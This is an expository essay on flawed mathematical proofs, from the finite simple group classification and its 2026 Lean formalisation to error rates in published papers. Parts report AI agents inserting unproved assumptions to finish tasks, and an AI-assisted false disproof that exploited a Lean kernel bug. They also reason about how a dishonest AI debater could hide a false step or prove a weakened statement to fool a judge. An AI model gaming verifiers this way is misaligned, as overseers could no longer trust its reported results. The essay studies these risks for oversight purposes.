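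Mathematicians can break finite groups down into simple groups, much as they can factor whole numbers into primes. The group of a cube's 24 rotations breaks down into three groups of two elements and one group of three, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a simple group, which cannot be broken down further.

The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. The infinite families are the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, and sixteen families of groups of Lie type. There are also 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Mathematicians had to construct the groups on the list and then prove that there were no others.

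The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Solomon recalls in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995) that Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, called it the "Thirty Years War".

The main strategy used involutions, transformations that undo themselves when repeated, such as a half-turn. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Any group with an even number of elements contains an involution. Mathematicians then studied the involution's centraliser, the set of transformations that give the same result whether applied before or after it, and tried to work out the whole group from this smaller part.

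In *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI*, Thompson (1974) admitted that his earlier work on one case was faulty because he had missed "the group ²F₄(2)" and the simple group that makes up half of it. That simple group was a global counterexample to his main theorem, which had left it off its list. Thompson corrected the theorem by adding it.

### The missing case

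In *An enormous theorem*, Elwes (2006) quotes Gorenstein's announcement that the classification of finite simple groups "was completed" in February 1981. But nobody had published a proof for the quasithin groups, which roughly resemble groups of small matrices over number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript that Gorenstein believed settled this case, but Mason had not finished it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with a 1,221-page proof in 2004.

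So for about twenty years, mathematicians used a theorem whose proof had a gap. Elwes writes that many people within the subject were sceptical. Finding this gap required much less mathematical skill than finding Kempe's or Deolalikar's mistakes. Anyone with a list of the cases, even a judge who understood none of the group theory, could have asked where each proof had appeared, and for the quasithin groups there was no answer.

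Corrections continued after the 2004 proof. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with a small case that earlier mathematicians had overlooked because of a miscalculation about one of the sporadic groups. By then, Solomon and others had spent years writing a second, better organised proof of the whole classification.

### Twenty-four days

In October 2026 Axiom Math, an AI company, produced a formal proof of the classification in Lean. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one participant had thought that formalising it would be "hopeless" for humans because of the length. But they expected that AI might do it soon, since the arguments needed less advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

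机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that the project team divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Dozens of AI agents claimed tasks, broke them into smaller ones, searched for results they could reuse and wrote Lean code. Human mathematicians helped with the hardest obstacles.

Some agents completed early tasks by adding unproved assumptions, and the team deleted tens of thousands of lines that depended on those assumptions. On 13 October dozens of agents produced code all day but finished only one milestone. The team then divided the remaining work into smaller pieces and required agents to explain how the pieces would combine to give the needed result.

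In 24 days, AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean code formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, more than 80 times as many lines as in the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books behind the proof. Lean checked every logical step, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run further tests before relying on AI-written code.

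Writing out every step exposed many errors in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and forgotten conditions. But Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve.

One was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, which had filled the best-known gap in the proof. A lemma stated that two quantities were equal. The agents found a group of 120 elements, SL₂(5), for which one quantity is 1 but the equation requires 2. Replacing "equal" with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

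### The false step in Walter's proof

The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains what "unbalanced" means. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group G, and it is normal if G can be broken down by separating it from the rest. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. If t is an involution in G, write C(t) for its centraliser. G is unbalanced if, for at least one t,

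O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G)

The alternating group on seven symbols is an example. It consists of the rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 7 that use an even number of swaps. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The centraliser of t has 24 elements, including the rotations of 5, 6 and 7 among themselves. Together with the identity, which moves nothing, those rotations form a normal subgroup of three elements, which is O(C(t)). But the whole group is simple and has an even number of elements, so O(G) contains only the identity. The group is therefore unbalanced. If we use only the numbers 1 to 6, the centraliser has eight elements, so its only subgroup with an odd number of elements is the identity alone.

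An odd part that appears only in the centraliser makes the whole group harder to work out, so the classification needed a theorem about which groups can be unbalanced. In 1979 Gilman and Solomon stated one version of it as a conjecture and described their paper as "one link in a chain of results" that would prove it. Walter's long argument appeared seven years later.

Walter asserted that a certain operation, applied to a group in a particular family of simple groups, never produces a group outside that family. Roughly, the operation is to take an involution acting on the group and look for simple groups within the part that the involution leaves unchanged. Axiom's agents found a case where the result is not in the family.

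Their example starts with PSL₂(49). Its elements are two-by-two matrices with determinant 1, where a matrix and its negative count as the same element. The entries come from a system of 49 numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are remainders after division by 7 and i² = −1.

Changing every entry a + bi to a − bi is an involution acting on the group, because doing it twice restores the original matrix. It leaves only the seven numbers with b = 0 unchanged. Matrices with entries from those seven numbers form the smaller simple group PSL₂(7), which is what the operation produces. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Walter's family excludes this group because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2.

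This is a local counterexample. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, like the theorem Kempe failed to prove, but it needed another argument.

Axiom consulted Solomon and another veteran of the classification, Richard Lyons. Borrowing the theorem from the newer proof of the classification would have meant relying on many other results that the team had not formalised. They instead found a new route based on a theory Solomon developed in 1976. The agents then proved a new theorem called "Preservation of simple tops", which shows that certain simple groups are preserved in passing between the subgroups that the argument compares.

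After finishing the formal proof, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that uses methods from the time of the original proof and does not need the new theorem. So the knowledge needed for a repair had existed for decades, whereas Enriques and Severi had to wait for new concepts.

### Why nobody noticed for forty years

The example with 49 numbers is small by the standards of the subject, and a specialist could have checked it in 1986, but it was hard to know that this step needed checking. A reader who tried the operation with 11 or 13 instead of 7 would probably have seen nothing wrong. The only Mersenne primes below 8,000 are 3, 7, 31 and 127.

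As in Kempe's case, the error was harder to notice because the theorem was true, so using it never led anyone to a false result. Thompson's earlier mistake was easier to detect because the main theorem was false, and anyone who compared his list with the missing group could have seen this. Discovering a new group could not have exposed Walter's mistake in the same way.

Few people were available to look for a fault in Walter's paper, and they had other things to do. Gorenstein had already announced that the classification was complete, so anyone who found a fault would probably have repaired a known theorem instead of discovering a new one. The experts who still worked on the proof were mainly writing a replacement, which gave the theorem better support but did not require them to check every line of the original.

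We don't know how many people read Walter's proof closely, so the forty years are weak evidence of how hard the error was to find. The agents had to prove each step in Lean, and the erroneous one could not be proved. They did not start with any special suspicion of Walter's paper.

### Accepting a proof from samples

According to 虎嗅网, Aschbacher has said that nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without making mistakes. A judge given such an argument may check some pages and accept the rest if those look sound.

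Checking a random sample of pages works well when errors are common, but it will probably miss a single fatal one. If one page out of 15,000 contains the fatal error, a judge who checks 150 pages at random has a 1% chance of reading it. If Axiom's 34 departures were each on a different page, the same judge would still have about a 71% chance of missing them all. These figures assume that the judge recognises every error on the pages checked, which Walter's readers evidently failed to do.

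A judge who accepted the classification after such a check would still have been right about the theorem, as were the referees of Kepler's conjecture. In both cases mathematicians had reasons to believe the result besides the pages they had checked. Nobody had found a denser packing in almost four centuries, and nobody was still discovering new sporadic groups. The proofs were also written by people who wanted them to be correct, and most of the errors turned out to be repairable.

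Finding no errors in a sample of pages cannot replace those other reasons. Kapranov and Voevodsky were also capable mathematicians who believed their proof, and their theorem was false. A dishonest debater would be a worse risk, because it could write 14,999 sound pages and rest a false conclusion on one bad step. Checking more of the sound pages would make the judge more confident without revealing the error.

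A debate protocol would leave it to a critic to find the bad step. Bob finds Alice's by following her false counts of primes, but a critic could not have found Walter's mistake that way. The classification and the Unbalanced Group Theorem are both true, so the critic would have had no false statement to follow before reaching the one inside Walter's argument, and would have had to examine the reasoning of one paper after another.

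Axiom's project shows that AI systems can now search on this scale, at least when Lean checks each step. The judge would have had far less to read, because once the critic had named Walter's assertion, the example of PSL₂(49) was enough to refute it.

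## What a machine-checked proof settles

Nobody noticed the false step in Walter's 1986 proof until AI agents tried to prove that step in Lean and failed. Once Lean has accepted a proof, readers no longer need to search it for false steps. They still have to find out which statement it proves, and mathematicians argued about that repeatedly in 2026.

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a very short example:

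theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl

The statement comes after the colon and the proof comes after ":=". Here the proof is the single word "rfl", which means that both sides have the same value. Lean computes both sides, gets 2 for each and accepts the theorem.

Longer proofs depend on types. Every object in Lean has a type, such as "natural number" for 7. A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If somebody gives the function a proof of something else, the types do not match and Lean rejects the step.

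A program called the kernel makes these checks. Other parts of Lean help people and AI systems write proofs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce. Lean should accept an invalid proof only if there is a fault in the kernel or in the computer system running it.

The kernel also relies on Lean's logic being consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, compare that logic with ordinary set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets. They prove that the two systems can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

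### Proofs written by AI systems

The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture took Hales's team about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems began to do such work in days, by reading an ordinary paper and writing the Lean code themselves. This is called autoformalisation. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Hales, Anthropic's system wrote it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib, the shared library that more than 700 people have built since 2017.

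Four days later OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that a smooth flow under an outside force can break down in a finite time. OpenAI said its agents found the proof in about 88 hours and the Lean version took another 17, according to a statement the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Lean would not have accepted a proof with a sign error, but we can infer little from three retractions in a few weeks about how many mistakes remain in the other papers.

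### Buzzard's four questions

In November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained on his blog Xena what to ask before believing that Lean has checked a theorem. His four questions are whether the Lean statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the standard axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

To illustrate the first question, Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

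∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it. Anthropic's version avoids the problem by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0.

A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that amounts to defining m as the smallest natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since n = n + 0 for every n, but Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. So m is 0 in Lean, and Lean will accept proofs of facts about 1/(m + 1), although the original text defined nothing.

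The instructions for an AI system in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) call this kind of mistake the "#1 failure mode" of autoformalisation. They tell the system never to weaken a statement to make it provable, and to leave the proof unfinished if the faithful statement is too hard to prove.

A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements easily, but some statements depend on many definitions. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups.

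Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered its main theorem.

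The other three questions are more mechanical, though answering the second can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could check it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the file containing the main theorem has to be among the files Lean compiles.

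The third question matters because anyone can add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. An author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean will list the axioms behind any theorem, so this trick is easy to detect.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's check of its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the website overstated what the files proved. This is one small site checking itself, but most of the mistakes were in the descriptions of the proofs.

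### A false disproof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, written with AI assistance, that the Lean kernel accepted. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain complicated definitions of new types. Part of such a definition could disappear before the kernel checked it, so someone could hide an object of the wrong type there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction,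 someone could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

The disproof had also passed a second kernel, nanoda. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy used was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. That copy accepted the object hidden from Lean's kernel. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

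Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later de Moura reported several. A cybersecurity AI from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. So a second kernel is useful, but it gives less protection against someone looking for an argument that will fool both.

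Kempe and Walter made honest mistakes, but an AI debater trained to get Lean to accept its proofs would have a reason to look for such weaknesses. Whatever Kumar's model was doing, its output was the kind of argument this training could reward.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reported in October that the developers had responded by adding four more kernels to Lean. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular, but a bug in that kernel would now have to let through a false proof about con-leche as well as the false theorem.

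A translation of con-leche into another programming language protects against faults in the software that runs it. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says the current way of using outside kernels will not work for the largest proposed libraries. Even so, if something looks wrong with a proof of ordinary size that several up-to-date kernels have accepted, a false step is now very unlikely to be the reason.

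### Lean proofs that differ from the written ones

Lean's approval applies only to the proof in the Lean file. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the theorem that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

ChatGPT received a proof based on two false claims, that the left side factorises as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1 instead of 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. Asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

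An AI system given Kempe's paper might do the same and return a valid proof of the four-colour theorem by another method. It would then be wrong to say that Lean had checked Kempe's proof. Such a substitution is a natural result of the usual procedure, in which the system revises its code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it.

Bastounis and colleagues found smaller differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma limits the size of a function's first m derivatives. The limit depends on m + 4 derivatives of another function in the written version and m + 5 in the Lean version. To prove it, the written version sums terms that shrink like 1/k³ over a two-dimensional grid, while the Lean version uses terms that shrink like 1/k⁴. Both sums are finite because any power above 2 is enough.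 A second estimate, about pressure, has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof.

Neither example reveals an error in OpenAI's paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is correct. They conclude that referees should check the written proof as they would any other.

Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, responded that the differences were unsurprising. He regards the Lean code as the proof and the 166-page paper as an AI-written explanation of it, which he found convincing but incomplete in places. He also argues that people must check all 423,500 lines, since a conceptual mistake in any of them would invalidate the proof. But people need to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel guarantees that the statement follows even if an intermediate lemma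 means something odd.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found similar differences in Anthropic's proof. The published source defines a modular elliptic curve geometrically, whereas the Lean code requires a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's counts. Asher did not find a proof in the code that the two definitions agree. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem does not involve modular elliptic curves, so this doesn't weaken the result, but anyone reusing the modularity step would need to know about the difference. Asher used AI agents to compare selected passages, and none of the differences found was a mathematical error.

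Splitting a written proof into parts and formalising each one separately may make the translation follow the original more closely. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that does this, but demonstrates it only in Euclidean geometry, where the steps are short.

Bastounis and colleagues are more pessimistic about translation in general. They prove that no program can always tell whether a definition like the definition of m above makes sense, even if it could determine which computer programs eventually stop. But this result is about a program that must handle every possible text, so it does not show that a careful translator will fail on ordinary papers. People also face the same difficulty with the worst cases.

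### Verification and understanding

People learn from the written proof, so its faults matter even when the theorem is correct. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration objecting to how AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. In a passage quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop.

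The history of the four-colour theorem supports them. Kempe's failed proof gave later mathematicians colour swaps and a plan for a proof, which they could not have got from the bare statement that four colours are enough. Few people will learn much from reading 13 million lines of Lean. But the judge in a debate protocol has a narrower job. A correct verdict is enough to reward the right debater, even if the judge never learns why the answer is true.

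In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but think a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library would mislead everyone who built on it.

### Disputes about the statement

Once several kernels have accepted a proof, a critic has little to gain by attacking its steps. The remaining disagreement is about what the statement means. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, in *Scientific American*, reported that the Navier-Stokes proof seemed to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean cannot check whether a result about a fluid with an outside force answers the question mathematicians cared about. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the chance of formalising the wrong statement "specification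 risk" and leave people to guard against it.

Meta's experience suggests that AI systems cannot yet reliably check whether a Lean translation is faithful. In the spring of 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean and used AI systems to check the translations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' responses. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry results the system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments cover at most two of the 26 books, but every file the users criticised had compiled.

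In the dispute over Euler's formula, Jonquières would have had to settle on an exact definition of a polyhedron to use Lean, but Lean could not have determined whether the picture frame ought to count as one. Lean also cannot supply a justification that nobody has, as Project LANA found with Mochizuki's proof.

In a debate with Lean as the judge, a dishonest debater would therefore do better to cheat on the statement than on the proof. It could prove an easier statement and present that as the answer, much as the debater in the iceberg example switched between two meanings. The honest debater could reply with a case where the Lean statement differs from the question, such as a = b = c = 0, which even a weak judge can check. If the statement depends on 10,000 lines of definitions, the honest debater first has to find the faulty one, and Lean won't flag it because all the definitions compile.

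## How often published proofs are wrong and how well they are judged

People remember the disputes over Kempe's, Wiles's and Mochizuki's proofs because something went wrong or may have gone wrong, so we cannot use these disputes to estimate how often ordinary published proofs are wrong. A judge needs a rough idea of that rate to decide how far to trust a proof that nobody has criticised.

Lists of errors are not a fair sample either. Bernstein complains in *Proof errors* that Wikipedia's list consists mainly of old examples and can lead readers to think the problem has gone away. His own list includes many recent errors, but it doesn't give an error rate because nobody has counted the sound proofs that appeared alongside them.

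### A third of the papers in one count

George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews* and read them more carefully than most reviewers did. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Lamport (2022) counted the errors that Bergman reported in these reviews. Lamport defined an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. This excludes misprints, and he also tried to leave out mistakes that were easy to correct.

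| What Bergman reported | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| An error of any kind | 17 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| An incorrect result | 8 (16%) | 11 (13%) |
| An error, but no incorrect result | 9 (18%) | 17 (20%) |

Two of the eight incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors.

The sample is only 84 papers, so even if they had been selected at random, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 24% to 44%. They were not a random selection, because all of them were in Bergman's own area, ring theory. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should be very different, but he has no data on them. The true rate in ring theory could also be higher, because Bergman could report only the errors he noticed.

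Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and got 17 both times. He found this reassuring, but he had settled one borderline case so that the second total would match the first.

Lamport told audiences in talks over about ten years that a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologised and explained that he should have said "incorrect proofs or theorems". For a judge deciding whether a theorem is true, the relevant figure from his data is about 13%.

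Rushby and von Henke checked one of Lamport's own proofs by machine, a proof about keeping computers' clocks synchronized. They found errors in four of its five lemmas and in its main theorem, according to *Errors in published proofs* (Aagaard, 1994). At one point, Lamport had shown only that an inequality held approximately, but his theorem needed it to hold exactly.

### What published corrections miss

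Counting published corrections would be easier than rereading papers, but would find far fewer errors. Lamport found only one article with such counts, by Joseph Grcar, who thought that authors and journals publish corrections for few errors. In his letter *Reliable Research Literature*, Cain (2007) accused some good journals of ignoring serious errors or obstructing corrections. He gave no figures, but described one way a known error can go unrecorded.

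Specialists may also know about an error without reporting it in print. *Errors in mathematics literature* (2013) quotes a passage describing "gray areas" where experts know that proofs are incomplete or partly wrong, and also know which results are safe to use. An outsider can't tell from the papers which results those are.

Brent chose the examples in his survey because they were instructive, and he counts gaps and unjustified assumptions as errors, so the survey cannot give an error rate for published proofs. It does show how errors survive, as in a paper Brent himself published in 1976. Other authors cited the paper several times, but nobody noticed its significant errors until 1997, when Donald Knuth was revising a textbook.

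He also found a false theorem that anyone with a computer could have tested. Write ζ(s) for the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and P(s) for the same sum over primes only. In 2016 a journal published a proof of a formula equivalent to

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

At s = 2 the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side about 1.2230. A reader can also see the error without a computer. Written as a sum of powers, the left side contains −2/30ˢ, because 30 is a product of three different primes. The right side has no such term, because it multiplies at most two primes together. A later author extended the formula and used it in a supposed proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Brent found the mistake when he tried to understand that proof.

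### Error rates from formalisation

Large formalisation projects may give a better measure of how often published proofs are wrong, because a system can work through thousands of papers without picking out the interesting ones. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released Lean versions of a very large collection of mostly recent papers. When its Gemini 4 model could not prove a result, it sometimes looked for a counterexample instead and had Lean check it.

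Noles reports in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that 1,109 of the collection's 27,939 papers (4.0%) have a section called "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1% for mathematics and 5.9% for computer science. In *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, miho gives a lower total of 25,031 papers but also puts the refuted share at about 4%. Another 75% or so have lesser remarks, such as differences in wording.

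These are rates of objections, and nobody yet knows how many of the objections are right. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still have to check whether the Lean statements match the papers. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that, according to records in the collection, nobody had contacted the papers' authors.

Some of the errors look minor. 新智元 describes a paper on Bayesian learning whose theorems assumed that a certain function reaches its lowest value. The model produced a counterexample, a curve that keeps getting closer to 0 without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. Other objections may be more serious. A 2026 conference paper claimed that adding a rule to a proof system makes it more powerful, but miho reports that the model produced an argument that the new rule already follows from the old ones.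 The model produced objections to three of the paper's claims but no repair.

The refuted share could also be too low. A system that finds its own proof of a theorem may report no refuted result even if the written proof is wrong, as ChatGPT did with the inequality that Bastounis and colleagues gave it. The refuted share is therefore comparable to Lamport's 13% for incorrect results, not his 33% for all errors. In addition, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) explains that the system takes some known theorems as axioms because the library has no formal proof of them. If one of those theorems is false, the system could miss every error that follows from it.

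A much smaller project shows how often translators make mistakes. The team behind *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) wrote 50 theorems in Lean by hand and reviewed them, then had AI models search for discrepancies:

| Result of the AI audit | Theorems |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The paper left out an assumption, which made the theorem false | 7 |
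| The team had made a mistake in its translation | 11 |

So the translators made more mistakes than the authors, even though people had written and reviewed every translation. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, like the condition in Fermat's Last Theorem that the numbers aren't zero. Any error rate depends on how literally we read the papers. Read literally, 14% of these theorems from a leading journal are false, but hardly any mathematician would call them false.

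The audit covered only the statements. Formalising the proofs usually turns up more problems, and Manuel Eberl, in an exchange with Paulson, thought it at most a slight exaggeration to say that any non-trivial written proof will probably contain mistakes, gaps or missing cases. However, *PaperFormalizer* (2026) points out that gaps in long technical proofs usually don't affect the main conclusions. The early record of OpenAI's 722 papers fits this. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 proofs that needed repairs and only 3 that OpenAI had withdrawn.

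### A false theorem with two proofs

Experts can also miss errors in the statement of a theorem. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem in number theory, and in 1942 George Whaples published another proof of it. One form of the theorem, restricted to whole numbers, is that a number must be an nth power if, for all but finitely many primes p, it leaves the same remainder as some nth power when divided by p.

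Shianghao Wang, a student at Princeton, refuted it in 1948 with the number 16. It is not the eighth power of any whole number or fraction, since its positive eighth root is √2. But it looks like an eighth power to every prime:

| Prime p | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number x | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Remainder of x⁸ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Remainder of 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

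The reason is that

x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)((x − 1)² + 1)((x + 1)² + 1)

We can choose x to make one of these factors divisible by p if 2, −2 or −1 has the same remainder as a square when divided by p. For an odd prime p, the product of two numbers that lack this property has it. So if −1 and 2 both lack it, their product −2 has it, and at least one of the three always works. The prime 2 also works, because 16 and 2⁸ are both even.

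For whole numbers, the theorem fails only when n is a multiple of 8, so anyone who tested it on second through seventh powers would have found nothing wrong.

John Tate, who was also a student at Princeton, later recalled that Wang came to his supervisor, Emil Artin, with a counterexample to a lemma used in the proof. Wang knew from this local counterexample where to look for a global one, and an hour or two later he had a counterexample to the theorem. Tate and the other students had heard one of the two proofs in a seminar without noticing a problem. Wang then proved a corrected theorem describing the exceptions.

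Whaples had good reason to think the theorem he was trying to prove was already established. Two mathematicians who share that belief are likely to overlook the same exception, so the second proof adds less support than an independent check would, even though a judge might reasonably treat it as strong evidence.

### Why flawed proofs of true theorems seem more common

Kempe, Tait, Walter, Enriques and Severi all published bad proofs of true theorems, and false theorems like Grunwald's seem rare by comparison. Bergman's reviews suggest that false theorems are less rare than these examples imply. Of the 28 papers with errors, 11 (39%) had an incorrect result, and some of the other 17 may have had false results that Bergman did not detect.

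One reason for a real difference is that mathematicians usually try to prove things they already have evidence for. They test examples and compare a conjecture with known results, which removes many false statements before anyone writes a proof. Brent gives the example of Paul Erdős, who correctly concluded in 1960 that a conjecture about multiplication was false. Brent says that his proof was wrong and that Erdős and András Sárközy corrected it only about twenty years later.

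False theorems are also easier to expose than bad proofs of true theorems, because someone who uses a false theorem may run into a contradiction or a counterexample. Suppose journals publish equal numbers of each every year. If the false theorems last ten years on average and the bad proofs last fifty, there will eventually be five times as many undetected bad proofs as false theorems. Errors that stood for a long time make better stories, so histories will contain too many bad proofs of true theorems.

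Errors can still take decades to be found. Bernstein lists a theorem about infinite sequences of algebraic objects that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961. Many people used it before Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002. A theorem implied by Irvine Noel Baker's 1970 argument went unrefuted until 2018, when Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that it was false.

Fame also distorts the comparison, because people remember Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which is famous and turned out to be true, while a false lemma in a little-read paper may be forgotten without anyone writing about it. Mathematicians also tend to forgive a false theorem if an extra condition makes it true, and describe the original as a true theorem with an oversight.

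Sometimes an error is found in a published proof and nobody knows whether the theorem itself is false. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem he had published eight years earlier in the *Annals of Mathematics*, and wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formalisation system that found counterexamples to a lemma in a published proof by Pham. The system's developers say that this proof fails but the theorem may still be correct.

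Bergman's figures suggest that the chance a paper has an incorrect result is about 13% before anybody finds an error in it, and rises to about 39% once a critic finds an error. In such cases, a sound objection should therefore make the judge much less confident in the theorem, but would not by itself show that the opposite answer is more likely.

### Experts disagree about a short proof

The people who judge proofs are another source of uncertainty. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus proof was valid. It set out to show that the integral of 1/x is ln x, the natural logarithm, and started from the rule

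∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c

which holds for every k except −1. As k approaches −1, xᵏ approaches 1/x and the fraction on the right approaches ln x. The proof concludes that the same equation holds in the limit.

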